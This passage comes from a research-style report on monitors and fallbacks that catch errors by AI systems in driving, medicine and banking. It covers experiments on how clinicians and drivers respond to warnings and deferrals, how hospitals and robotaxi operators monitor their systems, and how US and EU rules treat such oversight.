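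*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the movements of the car and everything around it for the next three seconds. If enough recent forecasts contain a collision, a fallback planner takes over from the main model. The planner steers around obstacles and adjusts the car's speed to keep a safe distance. The main model gets control back after 20 consecutive checks without a hazard.

Wang and colleagues added ARGUS to three driving models and ran each on 220 short routes in CARLA:

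| Driving model | Collisions per km, alone | Collisions per km, with ARGUS | Routes completed without a violation, alone | Routes completed without a violation, with ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.2 | 4.3 | 15% | 33% |
| UniAD | 10.7 | 4.9 | 14% | 40% |
| VAD | 10.7 | 5.2 | 17% | 39% |

Collisions fell by 51% on average, even counting any that the takeovers caused. About 64% of takeovers were necessary by the paper's definition, and the monitor caught 94% of the hazards. The routes were full of staged hazards, but four or five collisions per kilometre would still be far too many on a real road. On a second set of 20 long routes, no model completed any route without a violation, even with ARGUS.

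Better perception would not have removed most of the remaining collisions. When the researchers gave ARGUS perfect information from the simulator, the reduction in collisions grew only from 51% to 57%. The quality of the fallback mattered much more. In a smaller test on ten routes, they kept the monitor but simplified the fallback so that it only adjusted the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. UniAD then had 12.3 collisions per kilometre, while it had none with the full fallback. Changing the fallback in this way changes the repair rate r in the earlier formula.

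The threshold for taking over also affected how many of the same ten routes UniAD completed without a violation. Taking over at the first sign of a hazard caught every hazard, but 70% of the takeovers were unnecessary, and UniAD completed 30% of the routes without a violation. Waiting until about eight in ten checks gave a warning missed half of the hazards, and UniAD completed 20% of the routes without a violation. The best threshold was between these two and raised the share of routes completed without a violation to 60%.

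Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, tested a simpler response. Their system looks for obstacles within 1.3 metres on either side of the planned path and calculates how hard the car would have to brake. If d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and c is the closing speed in metres per second, the required deceleration is

c² / (2g), where g = d − 2.5 − 0.4c.

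The 2.5 metres are a safety gap, and the 0.4 seconds allow for delay. The brake activates when the required deceleration exceeds 3 m/s² or when no margin is left. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, an obstacle 30 metres away requires a deceleration of 2.1 m/s², so the brake does not activate, but at 20 metres the required deceleration rises to 3.7 m/s² and the brake activates.

The researchers ran the same driving model with and without the brake in 150 simulated scenes:

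| How the scene ended | Without the brake | With the brake |
|---|---|---|
| The car caused a collision | 35 | 12 |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 15 | 25 |
| The car left the road or its route | 34 | 38 |
| The car made too little progress | 1 | 5 |
| Full score | 65 | 70 |

Collisions the car caused fell by two-thirds, but scenes with any collision fell by only about a quarter, from 50 to 37. Of the 35 scenes in which the car had originally caused a collision, 11 now ended with another vehicle hitting it from behind, and only nine got a full score. Three scenes that had gone perfectly without the brake now ended in a collision the car caused. The contest the system was built for does not count being hit from behind as the car's fault, so its scoring rewards sudden braking. Hiratsuka and colleagues warn that sudden braking would be a serious hazard on real roads.

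A second run gave similar totals. Collisions the car caused fell from 33 to 10, and rear-end collisions rose from 15 to 23. Results for individual scenes are less reliable, because 38 of the 150 scenes scored differently in the two runs even without the brake. The researchers also tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so it may perform worse on new ones.

That tuning reduced false alarms, but the monitor also caught fewer collisions in time. On recorded runs, the monitor at a sensitive setting would have braked at least a second before 36 of 41 frontal collisions, but also in 38 of 62 runs without any incident, often because of cars parked at the kerb. At the chosen setting, it would have braked in time for 29 of the collisions and in 19 of the incident-free runs. For that setting, the researchers narrowed the corridor in which obstacles count. In six of the 12 collisions for which the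 monitor would not have braked in time, the obstacle entered the narrower corridor too late or not at all.

A brake cannot stop a car from drifting off the road, so they also considered a second monitor to flag whenever the car was too far from the centre of its route. With a limit of one metre, it gave at least a second's warning in 19 of 38 runs in which the car left the road or its route, but it also flagged 30 of 70 successful runs. The researchers decided not to use it.

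## Experiments with people who receive the warnings

An automatic brake activates whenever its monitor triggers it, but a doctor can ignore a correct flag, or take it seriously and still choose the wrong treatment. The repair rate r in the earlier formula therefore has to come from experiments with people. Fang and colleagues estimated how much their brain-bleed monitor would help radiologists but did not measure it.

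### Wrong answers without a warning

Experiments without a monitor show how much harm a warning could prevent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

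Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called only 23% of scans unremarkable, down from 63%. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group read only ten such scans, three times each.

AI errors can still mislead physicians who have been trained in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 14.0 percentage points lower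 on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

Telling people to ignore the AI would also do harm. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) measured doctors' accuracy before and after they saw an audio model's answer. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. Doctors who had disagreed with the model switched to its answer in 39% of cases where it was right and 30% where it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors could hardly tell good advice from bad, and a useful warning would have to widen the gap between those two switching rates.

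### Warnings shown beside the answer

The most direct test of an error warning is a randomized trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families, which played much the same role as the outside networks in the Stanford monitor.

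The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half as large as the drop in scores from wrong advice in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The result supports error warnings, but it is an average over cases with right and wrong advice, so the physicians may have rejected more errors, made better use of correct advice, or both. The effect of the traffic light also can't be separated from that of the general accuracy figure in this trial.

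Other experiments are less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises one in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another, hedged wording led people to accept fewer answers but did not improve people's accuracy, which suggests that they rejected right answers as well as wrong ones.

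In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Letting people answer when the model was unsure raised overall accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People mostly learned from the model's correct answers and seldom caught its errors. Specialists might do better in their own field.

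Even specialists dismiss correct warnings. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI acted as first reader, and the second readers missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the AI had marked. Doctors can also read a case correctly and still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents with misleading AI advice. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

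### Less care where there is no flag

A monitor can also change how people treat the outputs it does not flag. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four oncologists corrected AI outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same outlines again with a coloured map of the AI's uncertainty. With the map, they made 50% fewer edits in the least uncertain areas, and three of them worked 14% to 33% faster.

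Some of the change may come from practice, since everyone worked without the map first. The original outlines were also very good, so many of the skipped edits may have been unnecessary. But where the AI was confidently wrong, the oncologists were less likely to fix it. They also warned that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* found a similar shift among nine physicians. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their average trust in its outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds, which is a benefit only if they still find the errors.

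Suppose doctors working without a monitor catch 60 of an AI's 100 errors. A monitor then flags 50 of those 100 errors, and the doctors correct 45 of them. If the doctors become half as good at spotting the other 50, they catch 15 of them instead of 30. The total is still 60, so the hospital gains nothing from the monitor, even though the doctors corrected most of the errors it flagged.

Continuing to review some unflagged cases can catch errors that the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food benefits. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that met their error target fell from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if unflagged cases also stayed eligible for ordinary review. Combining the two kinds of review depended more on reviewers correcting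 the flagged cases, because those cases got no second check.

### How to word a deferral

When an AI system defers a case to a person, it can display a notice of the deferral, its uncertain answer, both or neither. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared all four options in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 people recruited online to look for animals in 80 wildlife photographs that an AI had deferred.

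Bondi and colleagues tested people on images chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. People were most accurate, at 61.9%, when told only that the AI had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they received no message. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew an image was difficult. Showing the AI's answer lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. People already agreed with most of the AI's right answers, so seeing them could help only a little, while seeing its wrong answers changed more people's answers.

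Withholding the answer was less successful in medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. An AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. In one group, it replaced doubtful predictions with "the model defers to you". The table covers the conditions with doubtful predictions:

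| | Treatment decisions that were correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to build a nearly perfect monitor, and a real one would do worse. Their monitor withheld every wrong prediction, and only 11% of the predictions it withheld were right. Simulations of deferral, such as those of CoDoC, assume that when the AI defers, clinicians decide as they would without AI, which was not true in this experiment.

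The clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to tick a box beforehand confirming that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions for which they saw a prediction. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than without AI, compared with 13 points more for the others. However, those who had used it were also older and more often physicians. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop from 62%.

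A third option is to show the reviewer the AI's evidence but not its answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. A fact-checking AI judged 87.7% of them correctly. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people took over the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and to 91.3% when they could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found. These figures imply that people judged about 85% of the 280 sentences correctly with the evidence and 71% without it. When people were also shown the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much.

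Explanations can help people who are able to check them. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 radiologists each reviewed 20 cases with advice from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan, which may be why reasoning helped in this experiment but not in the fact-checking one.

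### Drivers asked to take over

In a conditionally automated car, the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car asks. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how long this takes. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. One analysis they cite, covering 520 cases, found a mean of 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly but a minority take much longer, so a warning timed for the average driver would be too late for many.

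Drivers take over more slowly in traffic. In one study, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in an average of 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers averaged only 1.14 seconds, but those drivers were probably testers already watching the road.

EvoEye looks three seconds ahead, and its highway warnings came an average of 2.3 seconds before impact. After allowing for the stopping distance, that leaves a driver at 100 km/h about 0.6 seconds to start braking hard for a stationary obstacle. Even in the fastest study, drivers took longer than that on average, so such a warning comes too late to hand control to a driver who is looking at a phone.

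A simulator experiment at Delft, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), gave drivers seven seconds' warning at the same speed. By the same calculation, that leaves about 5.3 seconds to start braking, which is enough for most drivers but not for the slowest.

Drivers can also take the controls before they understand the scene. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites studies in which drivers responded quickly but then steered or braked poorly. Liang and colleagues likewise report that short deadlines produce fast, poor takeovers. Earlier warnings help up to a point, but drivers may mistake a very early one for a false alarm and ignore it.

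### When most alarms are false

Frequent alarms have been common in intensive care wards for decades. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, less than 23% of these alarms require any action. Useless alarms contribute to alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised and respond late, badly or not at all.

*AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* compared nurses' fatigue scores with the share of alarms they said needed no action. The average score was 27.6 when that share was below 30%, 31.2 when it was 30% to 50%, and 35.4 when it was above 70%. In one study covered by the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

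These are nurses' own reports, and tired nurses may remember more useless alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* recorded what nurses did. They responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms, meaning they checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and either dealt with the cause or told a doctor. After the hospital introduced a manual on managing alarms, the figure rose to 46.9%.

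These figures show how much a poor response rate could matter. If radiologists acted effectively on 39% of flags, a monitor that flagged 77% of errors would lead to an effective response for only 30% of them. The figures can't be used to estimate how quickly responses worsen as precision falls, because none comes from an experiment that varied the share of false alarms and timed the responses.

### How a queue forms

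Even a reviewer who takes every flag seriously has limited time. Suppose a radiologist needs five minutes to check a flagged scan. Ten flags an hour take 50 minutes, which seems manageable, and if one arrived every six minutes, none would have to wait. If they arrive at random, the average wait is

ρs / (2(1 − ρ)),

where s is the time per case and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the flags take up.

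| Flags per hour | Share of time used | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 12.5 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 27.5 minutes |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from ten flags an hour to 11 more than doubles the wait. Flags may also arrive in clusters, for instance when a scanner develops a fault. If six arrive at once, the last waits 25 minutes. The radiologist can check 12 scans an hour, but ten new flags arrive each hour, so clearing the extra six takes about three hours. If only 35% of flags are correct, as at the Stanford monitor's loosest threshold, the radiologist spends more than 30 of the 50 minutes of checking each hour on false alarms.

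Intensive care alarms can exceed this capacity. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites about 40 alarms per patient per hour. At 30 seconds each, the alarms from three patients would take up a nurse's entire hour.

### From an afternoon to months of use

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and contained far more errors than a working product should make. Half of the recommendations in the erroneous-advice trials were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 in the mammography study. Staff who see one error in a hundred outputs may check less carefully, or may be more surprised by a flag and take it more seriously. Jabbour and colleagues add that real clinicians feel more pressure to be right than people answering an online survey. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* points out that doctors usually know the patient's history and have more than two options.

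Staff might learn over time when to believe a monitor. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people practised predicting whether an AI was right from its confidence alone, and Jabbour and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people can learn to do this. But the AI's confidence was a much clearer signal than any real monitor gives, since a perfect observer could have used it to judge the AI's correctness with 97% accuracy.

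Practice can also change which kind of AI help is useful. As participants in Jain and colleagues' study got better at fact-checking, the AI's evidence stopped helping them, and seeing its verdicts made them less accurate. A hospital that tests a warning on new users could therefore choose a design that hinders them once they have more experience. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* calls for a long-term study of how confidence scores affect pathologists in training.

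Records from daily practice cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed up patients whose radiologist had disagreed with an AI's warning of a blood clot in the lung. On later scans, the AI and the radiologist agreed that there was a clot in 31% of cases and no clot in 65%. Some of those clots may have formed after the first scan, so the 31% is not the radiologists' error rate.

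Warnings can improve decisions in a working clinic. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians who reviewed the records found 12.7% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that checks their own decisions. But clinicians may respond differently to a warning that another AI is wrong.

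## What hospitals, banks and robotaxi operators run, and what rules require

Hospitals, banks and robotaxi operators already monitor their AI systems, but the monitoring they have documented mostly tracks whether a system is running and how it performs on average. None appears to have published results from daily use of a learned error predictor that scores each output.

### Mayo Clinic's 17 algorithms

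The most detailed hospital account is *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the radiology team at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms developed in-house. Most of them outline organs or process images. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week, and one algorithm that measures body composition accounts for nearly four-fifths of those runs.

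Each day, software emails IT staff if a job has crashed or used too much memory. Each week, the team checks run counts, failures, and changes in scanner settings or in the mix of patients. Once a year, it reviews each algorithm in depth and asks its users for comments. Before this monitoring began in earnest in 2024, the team often learned of missing results from the radiologists waiting for them.

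Run counts have revealed faults. An algorithm that maps nerve fibres stopped running because scanner staff had renamed a type of scan and the routing software no longer recognised it. A prostate algorithm stopped running after a change in the hospital's IT systems. Both normally ran about 30 times a week, so the drop to zero was obvious. A zero is harder to interpret for another of the 17 algorithms, which runs about three times a week. If its scans arrive at random, one week in 20 will have no runs by chance.

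A third problem took longer to explain. An algorithm that outlines head and neck arteries crashed more and more often during 2024. Each staff report looked like a separate case, but the annual review traced most of the crashes to very large images and very thin slices from a new type of CT scanner. When the algorithm produced no outline, specialists had to draw one from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm.

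That rule is the closest thing to an error predictor in Mayo's account. The team used past failures to identify inputs that would fail, then diverted them. But the rule predicts only crashes, which a computer records automatically. If an algorithm outlines the wrong region without crashing, the dashboard counts the run as successful.

Finding wrong outputs therefore depends on people. Staff can file a ticket when they notice an error. For four of the 17 algorithms, radiologists accept the output, reject it or send it for rework. For three, the team keeps the outlines specialists have corrected. Reviewers record no formal verdict for about half of the algorithms.

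An error predictor could learn little from these records. Only the three sets of corrected outlines measure the size of the error in each case. Tickets cover only errors that someone noticed and had time to report. Even the formal verdicts need checking, because one new user accidentally spent a week judging body-composition results while looking for something else.

### Monitoring at other hospitals

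Mayo is probably well ahead of most hospitals. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States in 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Most of the radiologists' AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. The most common way to monitor the AI was to review old cases by hand and compare its output with the radiologist's report, which misses any error that both make. Automated and statistical methods were much rarer.

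The radiologists lacked time and money for this work and were unsure how to extend it to many products. Their colleagues did not record AI errors consistently because it added to their workload, and some vendors had no clear process. Chow and colleagues chose people with a known interest in AI, so ordinary departments may do less. They cite a 2022 survey in which 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

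*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to monitor AI without known correct answers. The researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray AI products on 898 stored images at one NHS trust and 564 at another. Results reached a dashboard in an average of 20 seconds, and patient data stayed inside each hospital.

The service first looked for unusual images. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust, and most had quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. The researchers set the threshold just above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so the service would have flagged nearly a tenth of them whatever their quality.

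The service also tracked how often each product reported each finding. For every X-ray, it compared the output with the rate expected for a patient of that age and sex, and added up the evidence that the odds of a positive output had doubled. If a product normally reports a finding in 10% of similar patients, doubled odds would raise that to about 18%. Each positive output then adds ln(0.182/0.10), or 0.60, to the running total, and each negative one subtracts 0.10. A long run of extra positives pushes the total over a limit. The service used a separate chart to check for halved odds in the same way.

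Across the two products, two charts signalled doubled odds and two signalled halved odds. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts, so some of the four signals may be false alarms. A hospital could learn from a genuine signal that a product had begun to report, say, too many enlarged hearts, but a radiologist could not use it to identify which patient's result was wrong.

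The third signal was how often readers accepted the AI's output. This rate stayed steady at one trust, but at the other it rose from about 70% to about 83% over ten sessions, according to the fitted model. Nobody had established the right answers, so the readers may have learned to trust a good product or stopped checking it.

Luis and colleagues did not test any corrective action. They also lost part of their evidence because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days and they tried to collect the second trust's data after that.

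### Confidence-based triage in German breast screening

The German PRAIM study (Eisemann et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) is the largest documented example of an AI's confidence directing radiologists' work. It covered 463,094 women screened at 12 sites, 260,739 of them with AI support. Two radiologists still read every mammogram.

The AI labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal" because it was confident that they showed no cancer. When it rated a mammogram highly suspicious, it showed nothing unless the radiologist called the mammogram normal. It then displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area. Mammograms in between got no label.

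This warning, called the safety net, flags possible errors by the radiologist rather than the AI. It appeared for 3,959 women. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, 204 of whom had cancer. About one warning in 20 therefore helped find a cancer that a radiologist had been about to pass as normal. That precision is low, but missing a cancer is much worse than looking at a mammogram a second time.

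With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was about the same. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, so the groups may have differed in ways the statistical adjustment did not remove. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the safety net from that of the "normal" labels.

PRAIM relied on radiologists, not a second model, to catch the AI's mistakes. The radiologists found 20 cancers in mammograms that the AI had labelled normal. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed would be found only later.

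### What the FDA asks for after clearance

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the FDA, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. This system works better for a broken pump than for a wrong prediction, because a bleed that the AI missed looks like any other missed diagnosis unless someone connects it to the software.

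The FDA has been moving towards continuous monitoring, mostly through recommendations. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, it encouraged manufacturers to plan how they would track performance after release. In September 2025, it requested public comment on how to measure performance in real use and detect declines. Neither document would require hospitals or vendors to estimate the risk of error in each case.

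In their policy brief, Fang and colleagues urge policymakers to consider requiring vendors to set up post-deployment monitoring. Their own brain-bleed monitor is one candidate, but its published results come from stored scans.

### Banks publish little about their monitors

Banks run many models that score individual cases, but these scores are not error predictions. A fraud model's risk score for a payment is the base model's output, while an error predictor would estimate whether the fraud model had misjudged that payment. Banks do not appear to have published results for such a predictor in live use.

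Surveys describe oversight only in general terms. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decisions and only 2% were fully autonomous. This suggests that people remain involved in most decisions, but the figures don't show how many of the AI's errors they catch.

Automated trading is the exception, because its regulators require monitors that act on each output. Under a US rule in place since 2010, brokers that provide access to an exchange must check orders automatically before they go out and block those that exceed preset credit limits or look erroneous in price or size. EU rules require trading firms to have a kill function, which cancels all their unexecuted orders at once. The firms must also have a control that shuts down a strategy after a set number of repeated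 trades until a designated person turns it back on. Alerts about unusual trading must appear within five seconds.

These checks are fallbacks of the kind described earlier, and they work without estimating whether the model is right. They limit the damage from one type of error. A limit of $1 million per order blocks a $10 million order caused by a misplaced digit, but allows a $500,000 order based on a bad forecast. A model that steadily loses money on ordinary-sized trades may never trigger a check.

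### US guidance on bank models

On 17 April 2026, American banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Under SR 26-2, a bank should monitor whether each model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. It should also compare the model's outputs with what later happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. If the results drift too far from expectations, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. As described earlier, this comparison leaves out refused loan applicants, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid.

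The guidance sets no enforceable standard. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because both are new and changing quickly.

Whether SR 26-2 covers a bank's monitor depends on how the monitor is built. The guidance applies to complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A classifier trained to estimate the risk of an error in a credit score would meet that definition, so the bank should validate and monitor it like any other model. A hand-written rule that blocks loans above a fixed amount would not meet it. A language model that judges another model's answers would also be outside the guidance, even if it did the same job as the classifier.

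SR 26-2 also tells banks to consider risks that several models share, such as reliance on the same data. An error predictor and a credit model trained on the same loan records share this risk.

Regulators have begun to address the gap on generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. In November it published a framework for its examiners that covers ordinary uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, although it uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order.

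Its main principle is that controls could be stronger where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology (OCC, 2026). A basic program that can send payments may need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This fits the earlier formula, in which the loss L from an uncorrected error helps determine when a check is worthwhile.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks, but it comes closer than SR 26-2 to covering the monitoring of individual outputs. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may include real-time observation and may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, in addition to average performance. The framework also distinguishes a person who approves each output before use from one who watches the system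 and can step in. The second arrangement works only if the person has enough time to act, and the framework refers to a "practical ability to intervene".

State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Banks may therefore have to explain their AI monitoring more often, even though no rule requires them to predict errors case by case.

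### What robotaxi operators describe

Robotaxi companies describe their onboard monitors mostly in safety reports and blog posts. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars constantly check themselves for faults. A backup computer can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails, and a separate collision-avoidance system scans for obstacles.

The safe stop is called a minimal-risk condition. A car that can't continue its trip stops where it is least likely to cause a crash, ideally off the road. Stopping has its own dangers, as the braking experiments showed, so the risk depends heavily on where and how the car stops.

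Waymo's cars can also request help from a remote worker, for instance when it is unclear whether a road is closed. The worker gives information or suggests a route, and the car still drives itself. This form of deferral suits problems that can wait for an answer. A worker who needs ten seconds to reply can help a car waiting at a barrier, but not one that has misjudged a cyclist ahead. Requests can also pile up when many cars need help at once.

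Assessing these requests as an error signal requires knowing how often a car sends one when its plan was fine and how often it fails to send one when its plan was wrong. Operators do not appear to publish either figure. Waymo has published crash rates over tens of millions of driverless miles, which are considerably lower than its benchmarks for human drivers. Those rates measure the whole system, so they can't show whether a low rate comes from good driving, good monitoring or both, or whether a learned error predictor was involved.

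### Rules for automated driving

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the main international document on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It extends older standards on electronic faults and on hazards that occur without a fault. It covers the life of an AI component, from its requirements and training data to measures taken during operation. Compliance is voluntary, and developers choose their own monitoring methods.

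Binding rules are stricter about what a car must do when something goes wrong. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The system must check for failures throughout the drive and signal the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop, normally at least ten seconds after the signal. That is three seconds longer than drivers had in the Delft simulator experiment, so it should be enough for most of the slower drivers too.

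A robotaxi has no driver to consult. In January 2026, a UN working party approved draft global rules for automated driving systems in general. The draft requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitor and report on it once it is on the road. The draft does not single out error predictors, but a company that relied on one in its safety argument would need evidence that it works.

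American federal rules have relied more on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles and on recalls if a defect appears. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. California also requires companies that want to run driverless cars to certify that the cars can reach a minimal-risk condition and stay in contact with a remote operator.

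Crash reports omit errors that cause no crash, which are most of the examples a monitor would need to learn from. Nobody outside the robotaxi company can count these errors or check how many its monitor flagged.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most direct requirements for oversight of individual decisions. Developers of AI that the Act classes as high-risk must design it so that people can understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. Developers must also collect data on its performance after release. Organisations that use the system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people who have the authority to intervene.

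Those duties do not apply yet. Under European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, legislators postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management. The dates depend on the product:

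| Type of AI | Position under the AI Act | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Listed as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside safety assessment | High-risk as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Automated vehicles | Mainly left to vehicle law | No direct date |
| Fraud detection and trading | Not on the high-risk list | None |

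Medical AI may face fewer requirements than the table shows. Where medical device law already gives equal protection, the European Commission can limit the AI Act's overlapping requirements, and it must specify how by August 2027. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed a bigger change, which would move medical devices into the same category as vehicles, where few of the Act's articles apply directly.

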